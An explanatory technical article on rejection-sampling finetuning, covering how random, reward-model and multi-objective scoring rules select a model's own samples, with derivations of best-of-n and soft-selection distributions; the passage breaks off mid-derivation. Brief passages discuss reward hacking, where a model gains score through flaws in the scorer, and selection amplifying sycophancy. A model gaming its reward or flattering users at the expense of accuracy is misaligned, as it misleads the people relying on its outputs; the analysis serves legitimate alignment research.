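# How the scoring rule in rejection-sampling finetuning shapes a language model: random, reward-model and multi-objective selection

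## What is rejection-sampling finetuning, and where does the scoring rule enter?

Rejection-sampling finetuning trains a language model on a selection of its own outputs. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them, discards most of them, and trains the model on the rest, using the same loss as for human-written answers. The method is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its area.

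In rejection-sampling finetuning, the scoring rule decides which samples to keep. It may choose them at random, take those scored highest by a single model of human preferences, or combine several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Two runs that start with the same prompts, samples and training settings can still produce different models if their scoring rules keep different samples.

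### The procedure

The developer first chooses prompts. According to Lambert, the simplest choice is to reuse the prompts from an earlier round of supervised finetuning (training a model to raise the probability of given texts), though this risks some overfitting.

The current model then generates $n$ completions for each prompt, where a completion is one text produced in answer to the prompt. Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over completions $y$ for each prompt $x$, called the policy, and sampling means drawing from it $n$ times. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are, with lower values concentrating probability on the most likely words. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common temperature range, with 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt.

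Raising the temperature can lower the best score among $n$ completions, and a larger $n$ can make up for it. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sampled eight completions at a time from a seven-billion-parameter model and measured the average score of the best one, before the model was trained on any of them. That average fell from 3.41 at temperature 0.7 to 2.48 at temperature 1.0. Drawing 32 completions instead of eight at the higher temperature brought it back to 3.43, and training at that temperature produced a model that wrote more varied text. The best temperature can also change as a model is trained. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that after preference training, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples had moved to between 1.2 and 1.3.

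Next come the scores, and with them the choice. Call the set of prompt-completion pairs that the rule keeps $\mathcal{K}$. The developer finetunes the model's parameters $\theta$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{K}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The scoring rule enters this formula only through the set $\mathcal{K}$. The scores themselves do not appear, so a completion that won narrowly carries the same weight in training as one that won by a wide margin. Rejected completions have no effect, except that their probability may fall as that of the kept ones rises. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) regarded this as a waste of data. Their related method, *RS-DPO*, also uses lower-scoring completions. It draws 16 completions per prompt, keeps every pair whose scores are far enough apart, and trains with direct preference optimisation, a loss that raises the probability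 of the better completion in each pair relative to the worse one.

The developer may stop after one round or repeat the process with samples from the updated model. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round and continued until the average score levelled off, which took 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 completions per prompt and 15 to 18 rounds with eight. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a similar loop with 2,048 prompts and 32 completions per prompt, so each round generated 65,536 completions and trained on 2,048 of them.

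*RAFT* draws more samples than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual alternative at the time, but took less time in Dong and colleagues' tests. The slowest *RAFT* setting they timed finished in about 7 hours, against 8.7 for their fastest PPO run. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws one completion per prompt and updates the model as it goes. It typically needs four models in memory at once, whereas *RAFT* runs sampling, scoring and finetuning separately and loads one model at a time.

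### Where the scores come from

There is no answer key for a condolence letter or for advice on leaving a job. Developers usually score completions for such requests with a reward model, which takes a prompt and a completion and returns a single number. They commonly build one from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. They train it on pairs of completions to the same prompt, in which human or AI annotators have marked the better one.

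A standard statistical account of pairwise choice, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to these judgements. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score, $y_c$ for the chosen completion and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The probability that an annotator picks $y_c$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

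and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen completion leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises its score relative to the other completion's.

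The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. Both completions in a pair share a prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every completion to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The training therefore teaches a reward model to order completions to the same prompt, but not to put different prompts on a common scale. Even the ordering is far from perfect. The reward model that Dong and colleagues used agreed with the annotators on 75.48% of the validation pairs.

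A developer can also skip this training and prompt a general language model to judge the completions, giving it written instructions. Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward models. Judging is easier when the model is given the correct answer. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws in code, the judge model compared eight candidate analyses per query with a known description of the flaw, and the researchers kept only the queries with at least one correct analysis.

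When a computer can check the answer, a program can do the scoring by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known result. The score is then often just pass or fail, so many completions may tie for first place, and the rule needs a further criterion to choose among them. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, considers only runs that earned full credit from the checker and called the tool that the question required. It keeps at most two of these per question, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. These tie-breaks are part of the scoring rule, and they select for brevity as well as correctness.

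A pass-or-fail check also removes hard prompts, because a prompt with no passing completion contributes nothing to training. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robots, deliberately excludes such prompts. The researchers sample each prompt several times, keep the prompts on which only some attempts succeed, add a limited share of those on which all succeed, and drop those on which none do. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of failed attempts at repairing software. A second language model marked the faulty steps in each failed attempt, and training skipped the loss on those steps but kept them as context. Discarding failed attempts improved the rate of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software issues, by 2.4%, while filtering them step by step improved it by 3.7%.

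### Three families of rule

The simplest rule, random selection, ignores the scores and keeps one of the same $n$ completions by chance. It serves as a control because it shows what training on the model's own samples does without scoring. The code that accompanies Lambert's book therefore pairs each score-selected run with a random one. Lambert writes that if the scored run does not beat the random one, the reward model or the samples are giving no useful signal on that set of prompts.

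The second family is best-of-n with a single reward model: draw $n$ completions and keep the one with the highest score.

Multi-objective scoring combines two or more scores using a weighted sum, a product, a minimum, a threshold or a rule that switches between them. For *Llama 2*, Meta's team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because they thought the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. Some scores measure something other than the quality of the answer. Dong and colleagues also tried ranking completions by reward minus a penalty, which was larger the more likely the completion was under the trained model relative to the original model.

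### Best per prompt or best overall

"Keep the best" is an incomplete instruction. Suppose a developer has three prompts with three scored completions each and wants to train on three completions in total.

| Prompt | Scores | Kept by "best per prompt" | Kept by "best three overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6 | none |
| C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 | none |

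The overall rule gives the higher average score, 0.80 against 0.67. It also means the model trains three times on prompt A and never on the other two prompts.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the scores are comparable across prompts. If they come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, A's advantage may be an arbitrary offset. Subtracting 0.6 from all three of A's scores changes neither the reward model's training loss nor the choice under "best per prompt". But the best three overall become 0.6 from prompt B and 0.5 and 0.4 from prompt C, leaving prompt A out of the training set. Dong and colleagues therefore ranked within each prompt and called comparison across prompts meaningless for reward models of this sort. They acknowledge that a global ranking makes better use of the samples when scores are comparable. In the version they outline, the model writes one completion for each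 of many prompts and the developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction, which selects prompts as much as answers.

Pass-or-fail scores can be compared across prompts because a pass means the same thing for each one. But keeping every pass overrepresents easy prompts, which supply most of the passes. A cap reduces this imbalance. *Zephyrus-R1*, for example, keeps at most two runs per question. Selection within each prompt, by contrast, always keeps an answer, so the top answer to prompt C goes into the training set even if all three answers to C were bad.

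### One name for several procedures

Researchers use "rejection sampling" both for selecting among a model's answers and for training the model on the selected answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it to mean best-of-n selection when answering a question. Their system, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one a reward model scored highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to that model's unselected answers 68% of the time. This method leaves the weights unchanged, so the system must generate $n$ answers every time a user asks a question. In rejection-sampling finetuning, the developer samples and selects answers once, then trains the model on the selected ones. After training, the model generates only one answer to each question.

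"Rejection sampling" has an older and stricter meaning in statistics. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951. A statistician who cannot draw from a target distribution draws from an easier one instead, and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of the target distribution to the easier one at that point. The accepted draws then follow the target distribution.

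Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, carried this over to language models. Their target is the policy that best balances a high reward against staying close to the starting model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the balance. Sampling from this target means accepting a completion with probability

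$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates still in play. Take the scores of prompt A above, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With $\beta = 1$ the chances of acceptance on a first draw are 1, 0.90 and 0.82, so the scores hardly matter. With $\beta = 0.1$ they are 1, 0.37 and 0.14.

Random selection and best-of-n with one reward model are the two ends of a single scale, set by $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows without bound, every draw is accepted, so keeping one of them is random selection, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, only the top-scoring draw is accepted, which is best-of-n. Liu and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a measure of trust in the reward model, with a small value for an accurate and robust model and a larger one otherwise. They warn that best-of-n invites reward hacking (gaining score through flaws in the scorer, without the quality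 intended) because it relies entirely on the reward model. They used their accepted samples to build preference pairs. Rejection-sampling finetuning, as most papers describe it, uses the $\beta = 0$ limit.

### Origin and present use

Best-of-n selection came before finetuning on the selected outputs. *WebGPT* (2021) used a reward model and best-of-n but did not train on the outputs it selected. In April 2023, *RAFT* set out the loop of sampling, ranking and finetuning. That July, *Llama 2* described its own procedure as going "one step further" than best-of-n by using the selected outputs to update the model. A related line of work, on problems with known answers, kept the completions that got the answer right. *B-STaR* (2024) describes how two such methods, STaR and ReST-EM, sample from the latest model in each round but retrain from scratch. By 2024, rejection-sampling finetuning was a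 standard part of open training software such as *OpenRLHF*.

The method is still in use, largely with other scorers. Slinko and colleagues, at the software company JetBrains, call it a standard method for training agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools. *Marathoner* (2026) ran Kimi K3 as an agent on tens of thousands of synthetic tasks, kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, and finetuned a different model, with nine billion parameters, on them. The scoring rule works the same way there, but the finetuned model learns from another model's text, so results about models that train on their own samples may not apply.

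In other pipelines, rejection-sampling finetuning prepares the model for reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on models for physical-world agents, places it between two reinforcement learning stages and credits a 2025 DeepSeek paper for the pattern. The model from the first stage writes four candidate chains of reasoning per query, filters reduce these to about a million examples, and the developers train a clean pretrained checkpoint on them before the second stage. *Zephyrus-R1* tests finetuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and finetuning followed by reinforcement learning. It also shows that the supply of samples depends on the model that writes them. With the required tool, 31.7% of runs from a model with four billion parameters earned full credit, compared with 55.0% from one with 27 billion.

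These recent systems use tests and answer checks for much of the selection, whereas the chat models of 2023 relied on reward models. Lambert finds that developers have released no clear details of the finetuning step for preference training, and that it has no standard implementation.

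## What does picking the best of n samples do to a model's outputs?

Selection changes how often each of a model's completions appears, but it cannot produce a completion that the model would never have written. In effect, a scoring rule multiplies each completion's original probability by a weight. Random selection gives every completion a weight of 1, so the probabilities don't change. Best-of-$n$ gives the highest-scoring completions a weight of nearly $n$ and the lowest-scoring ones a weight close to zero.

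These weights describe the samples that the developer keeps. They also describe the finetuned model if it imitates those samples perfectly. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show why perfect imitation is the target of training. Their argument uses the KL divergence, which measures in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

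$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Supervised finetuning on selected samples minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $q$ is the distribution of those samples and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. With unlimited data and capacity, the model would reproduce $q$ exactly. Real finetuning only approximates $q$, so the results below about finetuned models describe an ideal case.

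### The best-of-n distribution

For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the model's probability of producing completion $y$, and let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's samples that score lower than $y$. Suppose that no two completions have the same score, and that each is so improbable that the model almost never produces it twice in $n$ draws.

For $y$ to win, one of the $n$ draws must be $y$ and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. Any of the $n$ draws could be the one that produces $y$, each with probability $\pi(y)$, and the others all score lower with probability $F(y)^{n-1}$. The probability that best-of-n returns $y$ is therefore

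$$\pi_n(y) = \pi(y) \cdot n\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

With $n = 4$, a completion that outscores half of the model's samples has a weight of $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$, so it appears half as often as it would without selection. One that outscores 90% of them has a weight of 2.9. The weight passes 1 at $F = 0.63$, so best-of-4 makes the top 37% of completions more common and the rest rarer. With $n = 32$, only the top 11% become more common.

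A model may well write the same short answer several times, and the formula then needs a correction. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact version, still assuming that different completions have different scores. Best-of-n returns $y$ when all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. Writing $F_{\le}(y)$ for the share of samples that score no higher than $y$,

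$$\pi_n(y) = F_{\le}(y)^n - F(y)^n.$$

The lowest-scoring completion has $F = 0$ and $F_{\le} = \pi(y)$, so best-of-$n$ selects it with probability $\pi(y)^n$, the probability that all $n$ samples are that completion.

### How often the selected sample wins

Imagine drawing $n+1$ completions, giving the first $n$ to best-of-n and keeping the last as a fresh sample for comparison. Each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh sample has it with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the selected completion outscores it with probability

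$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This gives 80% for $n = 4$, 94% for $n = 16$ and 97% for $n = 32$. Most of the gain comes from the first few samples, and doubling $n$ from 16 to 32 adds only three percentage points.

The win rate is lower when completions can repeat, and Beirami and colleagues prove that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper limit. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, selection with a large $n$ nearly always returns the better one. A fresh sample matches that answer half the time, so if a tie counts as half a win, the win rate approaches 75% rather than 100%.

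This calculation uses the same reward model to select the answer and to judge it. Human judges may disagree with that model. For the best-of-64 answers in *WebGPT*, the formula gives a win rate of about 98%, but human judges preferred them 68% of the time.

### How far the distribution moves

The KL divergence from the original policy to the best-of-n distribution follows from the weights. It is the average of $\log(nF^{n-1})$ over selected completions, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F]$. For a random sample, $F$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a selected sample, it is the largest of $n$ such values, and the logarithm of that largest value averages $-1/n$. The result is

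$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| $n$ | Share of completions that become more common | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 17% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 11% | 97% | 2.50 |
| 64 | 6% | 98% | 3.17 |

A divergence of 0.64 nats means that the selected completions are, on geometric average, about $e^{0.64} = 1.9$ times as likely as they were before selection.

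The formula does not depend on what the scores measure. A reward model for helpfulness and a rule that picks the longest completion move the distribution equally far at the same $n$, if neither produces ties. The KL divergence therefore measures how much the distribution changes, not whether it improves.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the example with two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, because selection can at most double the probability of the better answer. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and keeps growing with $n$.

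The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same completion twice among the $n$ draws. If no completion has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.002 nats when $\delta$ is one in a million and $n = 32$. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones often do not. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula clearly overstated the divergence of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model when $n$ was about 20. Their proof assumes a finite set of possible completions with distinct scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that Youssef Mroueh later obtained similar bounds without requiring distinct scores.

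Developers want a high win rate with a small divergence, since a model that stays close to its starting point is more likely to keep its other abilities. Best-of-n does well by this standard. Beirami and colleagues compared it with sampling until one completion reaches a fixed score. If that threshold admits the top 40% of completions, the chosen completion beats a fresh sample 80% of the time, the same as best-of-4, but the distribution moves by $\log(1/0.4) = 0.92$ nats instead of 0.64. The threshold method does need fewer draws, 2.5 on average instead of four.

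### Only the ranking counts

The best-of-n distribution depends on the scores only through $F(y)$, the share of samples that score lower. Multiplying every score by 100, or replacing each score $r$ with $e^r$, keeps the order the same and so selects the same completions. A reward model with a badly calibrated scale therefore does no harm as long as it ranks the completions to each prompt correctly. The scale can affect selection when completions are chosen by a fixed threshold or ranked together across all prompts.

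Sessa and colleagues use the ranking to connect best-of-n with reinforcement learning. The usual objective there, known as KL-regularised reinforcement learning, rewards a high average score and penalises movement away from the original policy:

$$\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

The solution to the KL-penalized reinforcement-learning problem is proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the same target that Liu and colleagues used for statistical rejection sampling. The best-of-n distribution also has this form, because $F^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log F}$. Selecting the best of $n$ therefore solves this problem with $\log F$ as the reward and a penalty of $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, which weakens as $n$ grows.

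The logarithm is steepest at the bottom of the ranking. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile raises $\log F$ by 0.69, while moving from the 90th to the 100th raises it by only 0.11. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad completions than to pick out exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n is more resistant to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning because $\log F$ has this shape and depends only on a completion's rank.

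This need not contradict Liu and colleagues' warning about best-of-n, because the two views concern different errors. Ranking protects against a score that is far too high, since the top completion is treated the same whatever its margin, but it doesn't help when a flawed completion ranks first.

### Repeated rounds

If imitation is perfect and the scorer stays the same, the effect of several rounds of best-of-n has a simple form. After the first round, the chance that a sample from the new model scores lower than $y$ is $F(y)^n$, because all $n$ of the original draws would have to score lower. A second round raises this to the power $n$ again, giving $F(y)^{n^2}$. After $t$ rounds it is

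$$F(y)^{n^t},$$

which is what a single round of best-of-$n^t$ would produce.

Repeating best-of-$n$ with a small $n$ takes fewer samples than doing it once with a large $n$. Two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16 but need eight draws per prompt instead of 16, and three rounds match best-of-64 with 12 draws. Sessa and colleagues built their training method on this result, using a small $n$ such as 2 and repeatedly updating the model they sample from.

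Selection pressure also builds up quickly over repeated rounds. Ten rounds with 32 completions each, within the range Dong and colleagues used for *RAFT*, would in the ideal case equal a single selection from $32^{10}$ completions, or about $10^{15}$. The KL formula gives about 34 nats for this. Real runs fall well short of that because imitation is imperfect, but a small $n$ in each round still does not guarantee a small change overall.

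In this ideal case, the selected samples alone determine the target, so it does not matter whether the developer continues from the latest weights or retrains from scratch in each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do.

### Soft selection

Soft selection keeps one of the $n$ completions by chance and favours those with higher scores. The probability of keeping completion $y_i$ is proportional to the exponential of its score:

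$$P(\text{keep } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is a temperature for selecting a completion, separate from the temperature used to sample text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, like $\beta$ in statistical rejection sampling, $\lambda$ gives best-of-n near zero and random selection at very large values. For three completions with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the selection probabilities are 37%, 33% and 30% at $\lambda = 1$, and 67%, 24% and 9% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

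Soft selection depends on the differences between scores as well as their ranking. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels, but multiplying them by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by 10. A developer who replaces one reward model with another may therefore accidentally change the strength of selection, even if both models rank every completion identically.

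As $n$ grows, the selected completions approach a distribution proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, the solution to KL-regularised reinforcement learning with $\beta = \lambda$. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining KL divergence by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

With 16 completions and $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 0.017 nats, so the selected outputs already follow the target distribution closely. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound exceeds 300 nats, which is too loose to be useful. Sharper selection needs many more samples to approach its target because the best completions must first appear among the candidates. Aminian and colleagues find that softer selection helps mainly when the reward model is poor.

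### What repeated soft selection does

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own selected outputs. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows a user four images for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images can end up in the training data of later models. Their mathematics applies equally to text. They represent the user's choice as soft selection with $\lambda = 1$ and assume perfect imitation.

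Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution after $t$ rounds. The next distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right],$$

where the average is over the other $n-1$ candidates, drawn from $p_t$. The derivation resembles the one for best-of-n. Any of the $n$ candidates could be $y$, and the fraction gives the chance that the rule then keeps it. The weight $H_t$ always lies between 0 and $n$, so a small number of candidates limits how much any completion can gain in one round.

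With a single candidate, the fraction equals 1 and selection is random. Training the model on its own unscored samples then leaves the ideal distribution unchanged after any number of rounds, so any change in a real experiment must come from imperfect imitation, a limited number of samples or a difference in how the developer draws them.

With very many candidates, the average in the denominator settles down and the weight becomes

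$$H_t(y) \to \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round then multiplies the distribution by another factor of $e^{r(y)}$, up to normalisation. After $t$ rounds it is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, which solves KL-regularised reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of selection ideally give the same result as reinforcement learning with a tenth of the KL penalty that corresponds to one round. The number of rounds therefore sets the strength of the penalty, even though the developer never adds one explicitly.

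#### The gain depends on the spread of scores

Selection has nothing to work with if all candidates are equally good. Ferbach and colleagues make this precise for the exponentiated reward $e^r$. If $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The proof compares two averages for a given set of candidates. Write $e_i$ for the exponentiated reward of candidate $i$. Soft selection returns an average of $\sum e_i^2 / \sum e_i$, while random selection returns $\sum e_i / n$. The difference between them is

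$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}(e_i - e_j)^2}{n\sum_i e_i},$$

which is zero only if all the candidates have the same reward. Averaging the squared differences over possible sets of candidates brings in the variance.

Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, with $e^r = 1$ and $e^r = 3$, and the developer draws two candidates. One round raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 62.5% and the average of $e^r$ from 2 to 2.25. This gain of 0.25 is above the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 0.17.

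#### The loss of diversity

As low-scoring completions disappear, the variance shrinks and so do the gains. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ eventually reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. If the starting model gives the top-scoring completions positive probability, only those completions remain, in their original proportions. For example, if two completions tie for the top score and start at 2% and 1%, they would end at 67% and 33%. A reward model that returns decimal scores rarely produces exact ties, so the ideal loop would usually end with a single completion per prompt.

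Selection can also reduce variety that the scorer does not measure. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and used a classifier's confidence as the reward. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. The reward was not designed to favour any category, but some categories grew and others shrank because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of picture. This small image experiment illustrates the theorem but does not show how fast a language model would lose variety.

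Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the analysis to preferences that change. They confirm that a distribution stays fixed under repeated soft selection only if all its remaining outputs have the same reward. They then let users' preferences drift towards what the model already produces. An output that starts out sufficiently more probable and more preferred than the others can become the only one the model produces. The final outputs therefore depend on the initial model and preferences, whereas under a fixed reward they are the highest-scoring ones.

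#### Mixing in reference data

A developer can limit this collapse by adding some unselected data in every round. The reference data might be human-written answers or random samples from the original model. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training data that comes from selection, with the rest drawn from a fixed reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y) + \alpha\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y).$$

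If training starts from $p_{\text{ref}}$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value by at least a fixed amount, which is again proportional to the variance. They also bound the distance from the reference data. If $\alpha$ is less than $1/n$, then after any number of rounds

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le \log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-n\alpha}.$$

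With four candidates and 10% selected data, the model can move at most 0.41 nats from the reference distribution. At 20% the limit is 1.39 nats, and at 25% or more the theorem gives no limit. The proof uses only the fact that selection can multiply a probability by at most $n$, so the same bound holds for best-of-n.

The condition on $\alpha$ is probably stricter than necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a third of the training data came from selection and the rest was real images. The categories stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Wei and colleagues find a similar effect when preferences change. Enough reference data leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point.

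### When selection makes a behaviour more common

Reward models do not score every behaviour a developer might care about, but selection can still change how often the unscored behaviours occur. Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three ways: type A with probability 60%, type B with 30%, and type C, the bad one, with 10%. Every A completion scores higher than every B completion, and every B completion scores higher than every C completion.

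| Selection | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Best-of-4, C scores highest and A lowest | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| Best-of-4, A scores highest and C lowest | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

If C scores highest, it is selected whenever it appears among the four draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$. If C scores lowest, it is selected only when all four draws are C, which happens with probability $0.1^4 = 0.01\%$. Random selection leaves C's probability at 10%.

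Best-of-n can make a behaviour at most $n$ times as common, but it can reduce the frequency of a behaviour that always scores lowest by a far larger factor.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a general version. They consider any behaviour that a completion either shows or does not show, such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). For one prompt, the score-behaviour curve $\eta(s)$ is the probability that a completion with score $s$ shows the behaviour. Their proposition covers two cases:

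- If $\eta(s)$ never falls as the score rises, best-of-n leaves the behaviour at least as common as before, and a larger $n$ never makes it rarer.
- If $\eta(s)$ never rises with the score, best-of-n leaves the behaviour at most as common as before, and a larger $n$ never makes it more common.

The proof has two steps. First, best-of-n selects on score alone, so a winning completion is as likely to show the behaviour as any other completion with the same score. The rate of the behaviour among selected completions is therefore the average of $\eta$ at the winning score, $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$.

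Second, selection shifts scores upwards. If a single sample scores at most $s$ with probability $G(s)$, the highest of $n$ samples does so with probability $G(s)^n$, which is never larger. Increasing $n$ shifts the scores further upwards. This shift can only raise the average of $\eta$ if $\eta$ rises with the score, and can only lower it if $\eta$ falls.

The argument also applies to soft selection. Wei and colleagues prove that the weight $H_t$ rises with the score. The weight averages 1 across the model's samples. If the behaviour also becomes more common as the score rises, soft selection gives extra weight to high-scoring completions, where the behaviour is most common.

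The size of the change depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of the lowest-scoring completions and 15% of the highest-scoring ones, rising in a straight line with the percentile of the score. Random selection then gives a rate of 10%, best-of-4 gives 13%, and best-of-32 gives 14.7%. The rate cannot exceed 15% for any $n$. Type C rose much further in the first example because the highest-scoring completions were all of that type.

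A type's share of the outputs can rise and then fall as $n$ grows. When C scores highest, type B ranks in the middle. Best-of-4 raises B's share from 30% to 53%, because B beats the common type A and C is often absent from the draws. Best-of-16 lowers it to 18.5%, because C appears in most sets of candidates. A test at a small $n$ can therefore show a type becoming more common when a larger $n$ would make it rarer.

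The curve must also describe completions to the same prompt. One prompt's completions might all score about 0.9 and show a behaviour 5% of the time, while another's all score about 0.3 and show it 25% of the time, with no relation between score and behaviour within either prompt. In a plot that pools the two, the behaviour would look rarer at higher scores, but choosing the best completion for each prompt would leave the average rate at 15%.

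If the curve is flat within each prompt, selection doesn't change how often the behaviour occurs. A large change after finetuning then suggests another cause, such as a difference between the training samples and the model's usual outputs. Africa and Mani report many such changes in their experiments.

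## What happens when the training samples are picked at random?

Training a model on a random selection of its own outputs often changes it, sometimes by a lot, even though the fixed-point result above shows that in theory it shouldn't. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on unscored programs it had written. Its success rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

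If the team had picked those programs with a reward model and compared the result only with the original model, they could easily have attributed the whole gain to the reward model.

### Why nothing should change, and why something does

Supervised finetuning moves the parameters in the direction that makes each training completion more probable, which is the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the completions come from the model's own distribution, these directions cancel on average:

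$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

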